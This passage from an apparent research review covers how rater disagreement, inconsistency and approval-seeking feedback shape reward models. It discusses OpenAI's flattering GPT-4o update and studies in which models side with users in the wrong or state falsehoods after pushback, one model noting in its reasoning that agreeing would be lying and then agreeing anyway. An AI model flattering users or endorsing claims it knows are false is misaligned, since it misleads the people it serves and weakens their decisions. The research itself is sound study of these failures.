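| CADE | Acceptability | 4 | 5.7 | 11.4% |
| Disentangling | Offensiveness | 5 | 32.3 | 0.5% |
| MHS | Violence | 5 | 5.9 | 36.3% |

With 32 raters, someone almost always dissents, but the number of raters doesn't fully explain disagreement. Unanimity was about 19 times as common in the violence dataset as in the hate speech dataset, though both had similar numbers of raters and equally long scales. Perhaps many comments in the violence dataset plainly contained no violence, whereas people often dispute what counts as hate. Researchers also check whether disagreement follows differences between people, which would suggest values, and whether the same person rates the same comment differently when asked again, which would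 suggest error.

### Differences between groups

Ali and colleagues tested whether ratings varied with gender, age, politics and ethnicity. They report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more so than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 found the answers about 41% less helpful than the youngest participants did.

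These percentages make the differences sound larger than they are. This type of statistical model normally estimates odds, so "18% less toxic" probably describes the odds of choosing a higher point on the scale. If half of women rated an answer 4 or 5 for toxicity, about 45% of men would. The 44% difference, the largest for emotional awareness, would mean 50% in one group and 59% in the other.

The differences also depended on the quality being judged. Of the 20 combinations of five qualities and four personal attributes, only seven showed a significant effect. Gender, for instance, affected ratings of toxicity and stereotypes but not helpfulness. Balancing a rater pool by gender may therefore change how the reward model scores toxicity and stereotypes without much changing how it scores helpfulness.

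Most of the disagreement was within groups. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. The other groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Members of every group disagreed with one another, so a developer could not recruit one person to represent a whole group's view.

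A real difference between groups can also be useless for predicting individual ratings. Suppose 50% of women and 45% of men would call an answer toxic, and the pool has equal numbers of each. Someone who always guesses "not toxic" is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing each rater's gender doesn't improve on that, because "not toxic" is still the best guess for men, and either guess is equally good for women. Over thousands of answers, though, replacing the men with women would change the verdict wherever opinion was almost evenly split.

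This helps explain why attempts to predict ratings from demographics have been discouraging. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) gave a model separate components for groups such as people aged 25 to 34. The model predicted individual judgements of toxic comments no better than a model without demographics or one that assigned raters to groups at random. Chen and colleagues, as described earlier, found that including demographics slightly lowered accuracy on PRISM.

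Zhang and Çöltekin dispute this conclusion, arguing that a single attribute is too crude. They described each rater by a combination of attributes, including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. They then trained a model to place raters who gave a text the same label close together and raters who disagreed further apart. To test how well it predicted each rater's labels on new texts, they used a hate speech dataset and the toxicity data that Orlikowski and colleagues had used. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive labels it finds.

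| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority verdicts | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate output for each rater, without demographics | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text plus a list of the rater's attributes | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Attributes rearranged by patterns of agreement | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The seemingly substantial gains were measured against weak models without demographics. About 45% of the test labels in the toxicity data were "toxic", so a program that called every text toxic would score about 0.62. That beats both models without demographics and comes close to the best one with them. On hate speech, the program would score 0.60. Zhang and Çöltekin also compared the models with a measure that doesn't depend on where the cut-off falls, and those with demographics still did better. Even so, the size of their advantage is weak evidence of how much demographics would add to a good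 model.

The test also contained many of the same people as the training data. Of the 2,316 raters in the hate speech data, 2,315 appeared in the training portion, so at most one person in the test was new to the model. A detailed profile can identify an individual rater. If a dataset contains only one conservative, bisexual mother in her forties with a doctorate, the model can learn her habits without learning anything about conservatives or mothers in general. About a third of the raters in the toxicity test were new, and separate results for them would be more informative.

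Shuffling whole profiles between raters would be a good control. Each rater would still have a distinctive profile, but it would describe someone else, so any remaining advantage would come from recognising individuals. None of the models in Zhang and Çöltekin's main comparison uses shuffled profiles. Their results make it plausible that combinations of attributes matter more than single ones, but they don't show that a developer could infer someone's views from a demographic form. The use of demographics to choose raters is better supported than their use to predict what raters would say.

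### When raters disagree with themselves

Two raters may disagree because of their values or because of error, but a rater who gives the same reply two very different scores seems to have made a mistake at least once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have worked hard to combine raters' preferences without first checking that the raters have any. They draw on public opinion research from 1964, in which the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart seemed to answer at random. People like to be cooperative, so they answer even when they have no opinion.

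Ghafouri and colleagues distinguished four types of response and looked for them in PRISM. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100.

| Type of response | Example of what the rater scored | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
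| Preference formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Failure of the measurement | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that anyone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

Each type calls for a different remedy. A developer should discard responses with no preference behind them, since no statistical method can recover an opinion the rater never had. Preferences formed on the spot still carry some information. The reply about Kanye West is both balanced and evasive, and the rater's score may depend on which quality she noticed first. More careful questions could help her weigh both. If the task confused people, the developer should fix the task. Only genuine preferences call for the methods in earlier sections, such as panels and personal weights.

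The 25 cases are 57% of the 44, but that figure can't be applied to raters' judgements in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 for their conflicting scores. They acknowledge that this selection rules out any estimate for consistent responses. They also classified each case by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about its content. They decided that all 18 conflicts over generic exchanges such as greetings had no preference behind them, largely because they could not imagine a reason to care about a greeting. A rater who entered the wrong score by accident could have produced the same kind of conflict.

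Some of these raters may not have contradicted themselves. In their sortition experiment, Sana and colleagues treated PRISM scores as comparable only within one turn of a conversation, and the same caution applies here. A rater could reasonably give a greeting 100 when it appears beside a garbled reply, and give the same greeting 50 when it appears beside a warmer one. To show that her preferences had changed, researchers would need to find that she ranked the same two replies in opposite orders.

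The paper's broader figure for PRISM has a more serious problem, because it includes cases where raters gave different scores to different replies, as they are supposed to do. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, about 20%, received inconsistent scores from the same person. When they required the replies to be identical as well as the prompts, only 65 of the 136 remained. In the other 71, the rater had seen different replies, or in one case a different prompt.

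A second count in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, puts the rate at 55% (24,138 of 43,933 pairs). PRISM showed people up to four competing replies to each opening prompt, and these may account for many of the extra pairs. Neither figure measures how often raters contradict themselves. Measuring this would require the number of exact repeats that people scored consistently, which the paper does not give.

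### Wording effects and the cost of filtering

PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100, provides stronger evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made nearly the same request in different words. In 17% of comparisons, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one person scored the first version 100 and the second 0.

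The paper also gives a higher figure for this dataset, with scores differing by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). But 392 of the 673 involved prompts that the researchers thought deserved different scores, such as two descriptions of cruelty to a cat, one far more graphic than the other. In their more careful count, which allows for such differences, 78 comparisons (12%) were strongly inconsistent. That is still enough to matter, though one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and only seven pairs were available.

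Random errors do limited damage to a reward model. Suppose 30% of raters choose between two answers at random and 90% of the rest prefer answer A. A then wins 78% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the random choices shrink the gap between the two answers' scores from 2.2 to about 1.3. With enough comparisons, the developer would still learn the right order but would underestimate how strongly people felt.

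Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. The average harm score for the reactor request was 80 with the first wording and 65 with the second. A reward model trained on such judgements could learn to treat the second wording as safer, and more ratings would only make it more confident. Adding varied raters would help only if some reacted to the wording in the opposite way.

A natural response is to remove inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated this and report that it changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness.

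That conclusion depends on a different measure of inconsistency that doesn't use repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts she had rated. A person who scores three privacy prompts 90, 95 and 100 will tend to look consistent, while someone who scores them 20, 60 and 95 will tend to look inconsistent, even if she noticed that the first was harmless and the third was dangerous. The measure may therefore rate people who condemn everything in a theme as more consistent than people who distinguish between its prompts.

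If the more consistent raters are also stricter, filtering by consistency would replace one set of values with a stricter set. In the simulation, keeping the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while keeping the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because the simulation drew only five raters at a time from the half it kept. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 changes came from selecting for consistency.

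Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits also barely predicted their inconsistency, which varied several times as much between themes as between people. A developer is therefore likely to gain more by rewriting confusing questions than by looking for a better type of rater. Repeating questions can help find the confusing ones, but it can miss words that raters interpret differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

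### Creative writing without obvious mistakes

Even consistent, genuine preferences are no use to a developer if its reward model can't learn them. Standard tests can hide this failure because they often include answers with factual or safety errors, and a reward model can score well by detecting those. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these cues.

The researchers had 20 language models write pieces in 51 categories, including eulogies, advertisements and science fiction, and discarded any with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained raters then scored the remaining pieces from 0 to 3, with the top score for originality and style. The researchers kept a pair of pieces only if at least two of three raters agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point. This produced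 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

Four conventional reward models, which output a score directly, preferred the better piece 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging did so 81.8% of the time. Leading reward models reach 95% on a standard benchmark that emphasises errors, safety and following instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly teach models to detect mistakes.

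The contrast is less clear than it appears from those two numbers. The 81.8% is the best of six results, from three reasoning models in two languages. The other five range from 50.3% to 73.3%, and the average of all six is about 65%. Among the ordinary reward models, one reached 62.6% in English, which is well above chance given 1,200 pairs. Another was built for mathematics, so its poor results on poetry aren't surprising. Two of the four have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which may be a copying error.

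Ying and colleagues also stress how much accuracy varied between genres, with one model scoring 18% on Chinese poetry and another 82%. Nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests it contained 11 pairs. The two models would then have judged two and nine pairs correctly, and some of that difference could easily be luck. Length may still have been a cue, because the preferred English pieces varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

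The right answers in this test also reflect the shared taste of people with eight hours of training in a particular set of standards. The team dropped pairs without sufficient agreement, which excluded many of the disagreements that interest supporters of varied raters, so the test doesn't show what happens to minority tastes. Several widely available reward models failed to pick up preferences on which trained people mostly agreed. The team tested only existing models, so the results don't show whether these models could have learned those preferences from the same raters.

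### What existing reward models already favour

A reward model's scores may also reflect influences other than its raters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven openly available reward models with the views of demographic groups in PRISM and in OpinionQA, a collection of 493 questions from surveys of Americans.

Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a survey question, then converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If a model scores two answers 1 and 0, their shares are 73% and 27%. If a group of people split 60 to 40, the shares differ by 13 percentage points, and the model's alignment with the group on that question is 0.87 out of 1.

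Alignment depended far more on the reward model than on the group. Across models, alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. People from the American South and people with less formal education were among the groups they matched best. Elle also found that telling a reward model which group to represent usually didn't bring its scores closer to that group's views.

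A shared order suggests a common influence, but the method alone could also produce that order. If the reward model in the example had scored the answers 10 and 0, the shares would have been almost 100% and 0%, and its alignment would have fallen to 0.60, even though it would still have preferred the same answer. A model whose scores are close together produces nearly equal shares, so it appears closest to groups whose members are evenly divided. This may be partly why the models matched groups with extreme political views less well.

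Elle did not train the seven reward models, which differ in their starting models, data and training methods. The study can therefore show whose opinions a finished reward model resembles, but not whether its raters caused the resemblance. On tests of stereotypes, the seven models had no common pattern. One never preferred an answer saying there wasn't enough information, while another strongly favoured such answers. Different rater pools could have produced these results, but so could the other differences between the models.

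One possible shared influence is the text that language models learn from before any rater is involved. Reward models usually start as language models, so they could inherit leanings from that text. Lai and colleagues suggest something similar about language models. They had four models, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, judge the online comments in the four datasets described earlier, then looked at cases where a model chose a label that no human rater had chosen.

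All four models diverged from the same demographic groups in these cases, and the larger models were more confident in such labels than the smaller ones. Lai and colleagues think the text used for initial training is probably the cause, because models of different sizes and families showed the same pattern. But all four were later trained to follow instructions, which often involves human feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages of training.

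### Training on different groups' feedback

To measure the rater pool's influence, researchers must change the raters and keep everything else the same. Ali and colleagues came closest. They used DPO to train copies of seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on feedback from different groups of raters. Within each comparison, every group supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the copies' answers. Its scores had agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time.

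| Groups compared | Quality | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The paper describes these as differences of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. All three were statistically significant and specific to the quality that raters had judged. For instance, training on women's ratings of toxicity had no detectable effect on emotional awareness. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that changing who gives feedback changes what a model writes.

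Black participants had given the original answers higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their feedback scored lower for it. One possible reason is that feedback from people who are already satisfied with an answer changes a model less. Another is that GPT-4o-mini's scoring may be closer to White liberals' idea of emotional awareness. In that case, a model could have learned exactly what Black participants wanted and scored lower as a result. People from each group would need to judge both models to find out, and without that test, the paper's claim that one group's feedback improved the models is premature.

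Using seven language models also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because all seven learned from the same sets of ratings. The results show that the effect doesn't depend on one starting model. To learn whether another sample of women and men would produce the same difference, the researchers would have to recruit new raters and train again, as with the single panel in the sortition experiment.

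The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of group. Ali and colleagues trained models on the toxicity ratings in five ways and measured the change from the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority verdict | −0.158 |
| One rater's verdict for each answer | −0.146 |
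| Only answers with complete agreement | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping all ratings and taking the majority verdict was 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers shouldn't treat it as noise. Some of the advantage of keeping all ratings may come from having more data. Raters disagreed about most answers, so requiring complete agreement would have removed most of the dataset. Keeping every rating provided about three per answer.

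Averaging worked much better than using one rater's verdict, and the amount of data can't explain why, because both methods give one rating per answer. Averaging could have helped because each person contributed a different point of view, as supporters of varied raters would expect. But it could also have helped if everyone had the same point of view and made random mistakes, since an average of three imprecise ratings is more accurate than a single one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train one model on three people's ratings of each answer and another on three ratings from the same person, made weeks apart. If averaging mainly removes mistakes, the second model should do about as well as the first.

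## Whether people approve of what serves them

Averaging raters' judgements doesn't remove a mistake they all make, and the most likely shared mistake is preferring answers that take the user's side. This matters most for personalised reward models and for the view that a reward model should encode users' preferences, because both treat a user's approval as a sign that an answer was good for her.

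Approval is a person's reaction to an answer when she reads it, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two drafts. Her considered preference is what she would choose with the relevant information and time to think. Her interest is what makes her life go better. Suppose a man stays away from his brother's wedding after a quarrel and asks a chatbot whether he was right. He approves of a reply that says he was. A week later he learns that his brother had kept a seat for him, and wishes the chatbot had told him to call and apologise. But if he is too proud to want that advice however long he thinks, and losing his brother would make his life worse, then even his considered preference differs from his interest.

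Some philosophers define a person's interest as what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, so they deny that the two can differ. The dispute makes little difference to a reward model, because an ordinary comparison records only the rater's approval.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

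OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

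Suppose a frank reply scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but the flattering reply scores 1 point higher on the thumbs signal. If the developer adds the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.3, the frank reply still leads by 0.2. With a weight of 0.6, it trails by 0.1, and the model starts to flatter even though nobody has changed their judgement of either reply.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

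The episode is a rare case in which a developer had both expert and user opinions of the same model and has said which it followed. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not say how much each contributed. The signal may have been a small part of the problem.

The company's two accounts also propose different remedies. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release and offer more personalisation. These measures mostly seek better evidence from users. In the later account, OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase for users. It also committed to blocking a launch over staff doubts even when users' reactions look good, which allows staff to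 overrule users.

### What flattery does to people who like it

Controlled experiments give clearer evidence than one company's mistake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged that all of these posters behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

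The team then ran three experiments with people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported the first and third experiments in a preprint with the same title. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement, in points on a seven-point scale.

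| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Participant's own quarrel | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants rated replies higher when the replies made them surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. They also trusted a source more when it endorsed them, and were more willing to consult it again. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered its ratings but did not reduce its influence.

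These results show that a reward based on approval can favour replies that make people more stubborn. They are weaker evidence that such replies work against people's interests. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already judged the participant to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the real quarrels, and some people apologise too readily. The experiments also compared only endorsement with outright disapproval, and users might like a reply that did neither as much as one that endorsed them.

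*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than users of the neutral one, and found the conversations more helpful. But they rated their satisfaction with real social contact lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

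That difference is small, and the team had registered the measure as exploratory. They found no significant effect on time spent with other people, intellectual humility or how well participants felt others understood them. The harm looks modest over three weeks, but a developer could not have detected it from users' session ratings.

In a separate experiment, 500 people talked to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Tastes differ, but a reward fitted to each person would give more than half of these people a sycophantic chatbot. Both trained versions in PRISM-X became more sycophantic, which suggests the risk is real.

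### Why a more varied pool does not remove the bias

Sharma and colleagues found early evidence in 2023 that this liking for agreement affects training data. People were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers allowed for truthfulness and other qualities (reported in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*).

Shapira and colleagues work out what follows for the reward. They take prompts in which the user has signalled a false belief and consider every pair made up of one reply that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. If P is the share of raters who prefer the endorsing reply, then

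bias = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs

When the Bradley–Terry model describes raters' choices accurately, endorsing replies get a higher average reward exactly when this bias is positive. The average difference in reward can be negative even if raters usually prefer endorsement, because a few errors that they firmly reject can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose 55% of raters prefer endorsement in nine pairs out of ten, and 95% prefer correction in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. The endorsing reply's reward is higher by about 0.2 in each of the nine pairs and lower by about 2.9 in the tenth, so the average difference is about −0.1.

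Without such errors, training can greatly enlarge a mild preference. If 55% of raters prefer endorsement in every pair, the reward gap is 0.2. With β at 0.1, training then multiplies the odds that the language model endorses the false belief by e², or about 7.4. If the model endorsed the belief 20% of the time before this training, the rate rises to 65%.

Mixing raters with opposite views cancels out only one of two possible reasons for preferring a reply that endorses a user's mistake. The first is that some raters share the mistake. If those who share it choose the endorsing reply 70% of the time and the others choose it 30% of the time, an evenly mixed pool splits 50 to 50, which is still only a tie between a falsehood and its correction. The second is that the reply sounds supportive, whatever the raters themselves believe. If that adds ten percentage points in both groups, the shares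 become 80% and 40%, and the mixed pool favours endorsement by 60 to 40. Recruiting more raters of both kinds would measure the 60% more precisely but would not reduce it.

The second bias favours whoever is asking, so it can raise the score for agreeing with a conservative on one prompt and with a liberal on the next. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can therefore learn to reward agreement even from data that covers both sides of an issue. Choosing raters with varied personalities may not help either. Cheng and colleagues found that none of the traits they measured significantly changed people's preference for the sycophantic replies. However, all their participants were in the United States, and other cultures may value flattery less.

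Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, since a user whose prompt contains a mistake will usually believe it. If they are right, this complicates Cai and Li's argument that users are the best experts on such replies. A user knows her needs better than a contractor does, but the contractor is more likely to notice when she is wrong.

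To see whether existing reward models have the bias, the team took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion to each. A language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction more often than not. When the team used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, picking from a larger number increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The experiment shows that a bias in the reward changes behaviour, but not that raters caused the bias, because the team did not train the reward models on different raters' choices.

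### How readily recent models give way

Short tests now find little factual sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rates of zero in 22 of 24 results from brief probes of recent models, and takes this as a sign that the test has become too easy. The samples were tiny. In ten personal disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the same models, accepted the user's framing half the time under ordinary prompting.

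Longer conversations give a different result. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who holds a mistaken belief, never concedes and brings a new argument every turn. The conversation ended when the tested model stated the false belief as true, or after 25 turns. The table shows how often models had given in by the fifth turn and by the last, when tested on 100 factual mistakes and 100 stereotypes.

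| Model | Factual mistakes, 5 turns | Factual mistakes, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

These totals are cumulative, so they could only rise as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 still held its position on 38 factual mistakes after ten turns. It gave way on eight of them in the next five turns, but on only two in each five-turn block after that. A stubborn user seems to find the weak points early rather than wear the model down steadily. The factual totals also include between 2 and 8 questions per model that the model never answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every conversation, including its own, and agreed with a human checker on 88 of 100 replies.

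Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the table doesn't show how often these models mislead people in ordinary use. It does show that a model can have the correct answer and still agree with a false claim. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it would be lying to agree that traffic lights weigh cars, but it agreed anyway in its reply. Tang and colleagues found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the cases they analysed, depending on the model. Emotional appeals weakened models' positions more often than other tactics did.

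The experiment cannot show how much of this came from raters. An Olmo model with only the first stage of training gave way on 8% of stereotypes, and two versions with further training gave way on 44% and 62%. The later training may not explain the difference, since the first model often repeated itself instead of engaging with the user, and the researchers warn against a direct comparison.

### What expert raters can settle

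Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to the reward. The developer lowers the score of any reply that endorses a false belief, by just enough that training does not make such replies more common. In the example with a reward gap of 0.2, the deduction is 0.2. They proved that this correction changes the model as little as possible, but have not tested how a model trained with it behaves. The correction also requires someone to know that the belief is false.

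Ordinary raters often can't tell whether a claim is supported, even when the evidence is in front of them. In SEAHORSE, a collection of judgements of summaries that Gehrmann used, raters agreed with each other 73% of the time on whether an article supported its summary. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time on the same kind of question, but the models he tested matched the human verdicts only 70 to 74% of the time. He suggests that the two models rely on similar features, so their agreement may reflect that similarity more than accuracy.

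Gehrmann cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning may produce errors that people find increasingly difficult to detect. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, ten contain blunders that raters notice and ten contain subtle errors that they miss. If training removes only the blunders, about 89 answers in 100 will be right and 11 subtly wrong, and raters will approve of them all. The model has improved, but its ratings are no help in finding the remaining errors. If the wrong answers also sound more confident, further training may favour them, since some reward models score confident answers higher.

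Better raters are the obvious remedy for such errors. Gehrmann, citing Freitag and colleagues (2021), says that a change in the quality of ratings can drastically change the conclusions. He also warns that people qualified to judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire.

If a professional translator notices that the translation of a contract has dropped the word "not", her judgment should outweigh any number of thumbs-up ratings. But when two translations are both accurate, her view of which reads better is a trained taste, and the people who will read the text may reasonably disagree.

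Personal advice mixes questions of fact and value. A family therapist may know what usually happens when brothers stop speaking, and that knowledge should count for more than a layman's guess, but she has no comparable expertise on whether a particular man ought to forgive his brother. A rubric can separate these questions so that the expert marks only the criteria she is qualified to judge. Gehrmann lists HealthBench, a 2025 health benchmark, among the tests that use rubrics.

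Experts can also miss a bias outside their field of attention, as OpenAI's testers did when they noticed the tone and overlooked the flattery.

### Better questions or other judges

One response to this evidence is that users should not set the target at all. They reward replies that make them stubborn, and Cheng and colleagues found that users often describe flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that it was ultimately responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

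A developer that overrules its users has interests of its own. People return to sycophantic models, as Cheng and colleagues point out, so a company has little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy. Users' approval is also some evidence of what serves them. Someone who can't sleep after a funeral may be right to want comfort, and feeling better after a conversation is itself a benefit. For tone and layout, what users like is usually what serves them.

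The other response is to keep asking users but change the question. People's explanations of their choices give this some support. Those who saw only one chatbot, a flattering one, often thought it was impartial. Those who tried three and chose the flattering one mostly praised its understanding, not its advice. A developer might therefore learn more by asking users separately which reply was kinder and which gave better advice than by asking only which reply they prefer.

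Asking people later is less certain to help. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study kept finding the sycophantic chatbot more helpful throughout the three weeks, so measuring long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, could also reward flattery. But they gave these ratings at the end of each session. The man who missed the wedding could better judge the advice after he had spoken to his brother, or failed to. Waiting for that would produce far fewer ratings, and some people would never find out how the other side saw the quarrel.

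A developer could also ask the other side of a conflict. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tries this with simulated people. Given a user's account of a conflict, a language model lists others with something at stake and picks the most relevant. It writes several replies, some from those people's points of view, and then judges whether each person, including the user, would veto each reply. Training uses a variant of DPO and favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes. The veto prevents the user's friends from outvoting his brother, which a majority vote would allow.

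In disputes where a crowd had judged the user to be wrong, training reduced the rate at which the model sided with the user from 75.0% to 34.1%. Another test gave the model each party's account of the same conflict separately. The model cleared both parties of blame in 62.9% of cases before training and 26.6% after.

This kind of variety can correct a bias that demographic variety does not, because the brother has no reason to enjoy hearing that the user was right. By the same reasoning, the landlord's tenant would have a say in advice about the deposit. But a language model invented these people and guessed their objections. The team also adjusted its method until the model endorsed users about as often as human advisers do, so the target still depended partly on human judgement. The experiment included no real brothers or tenants, so it does not show whether they would veto the same replies.

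## What one score does to divided preferences

Raters can disagree even when a developer has recruited suitable people and asked them careful questions. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so fitting one to their feedback favours some raters' preferences over others', even if nobody at the company has decided which to favour.

Suppose raters compare three answers to the request for a hangover joke: A jokes about drinking, B jokes about headaches, and C contains no joke. Sixty percent of the raters rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 percent dislike jokes about alcohol and rank them B, C, A. A would beat either of the others 60 to 40 in a head-to-head vote, yet a reward model fitted to these raters' comparisons gives B the highest score.

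### Why the second choice can win

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the alternatives. Suppose answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 0.6. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, so it averages 0.7. C wins 40% against A and none against B, so it averages 0.2.

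Training finds the scores at which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins gets the highest score. Here the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
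| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Three scores can't reproduce all three splits, and the best compromise ranks the first pair in the wrong order. Training the language model then magnifies the error. If A and B were equally likely before training and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the finished model will write B about 21 times as often as A.

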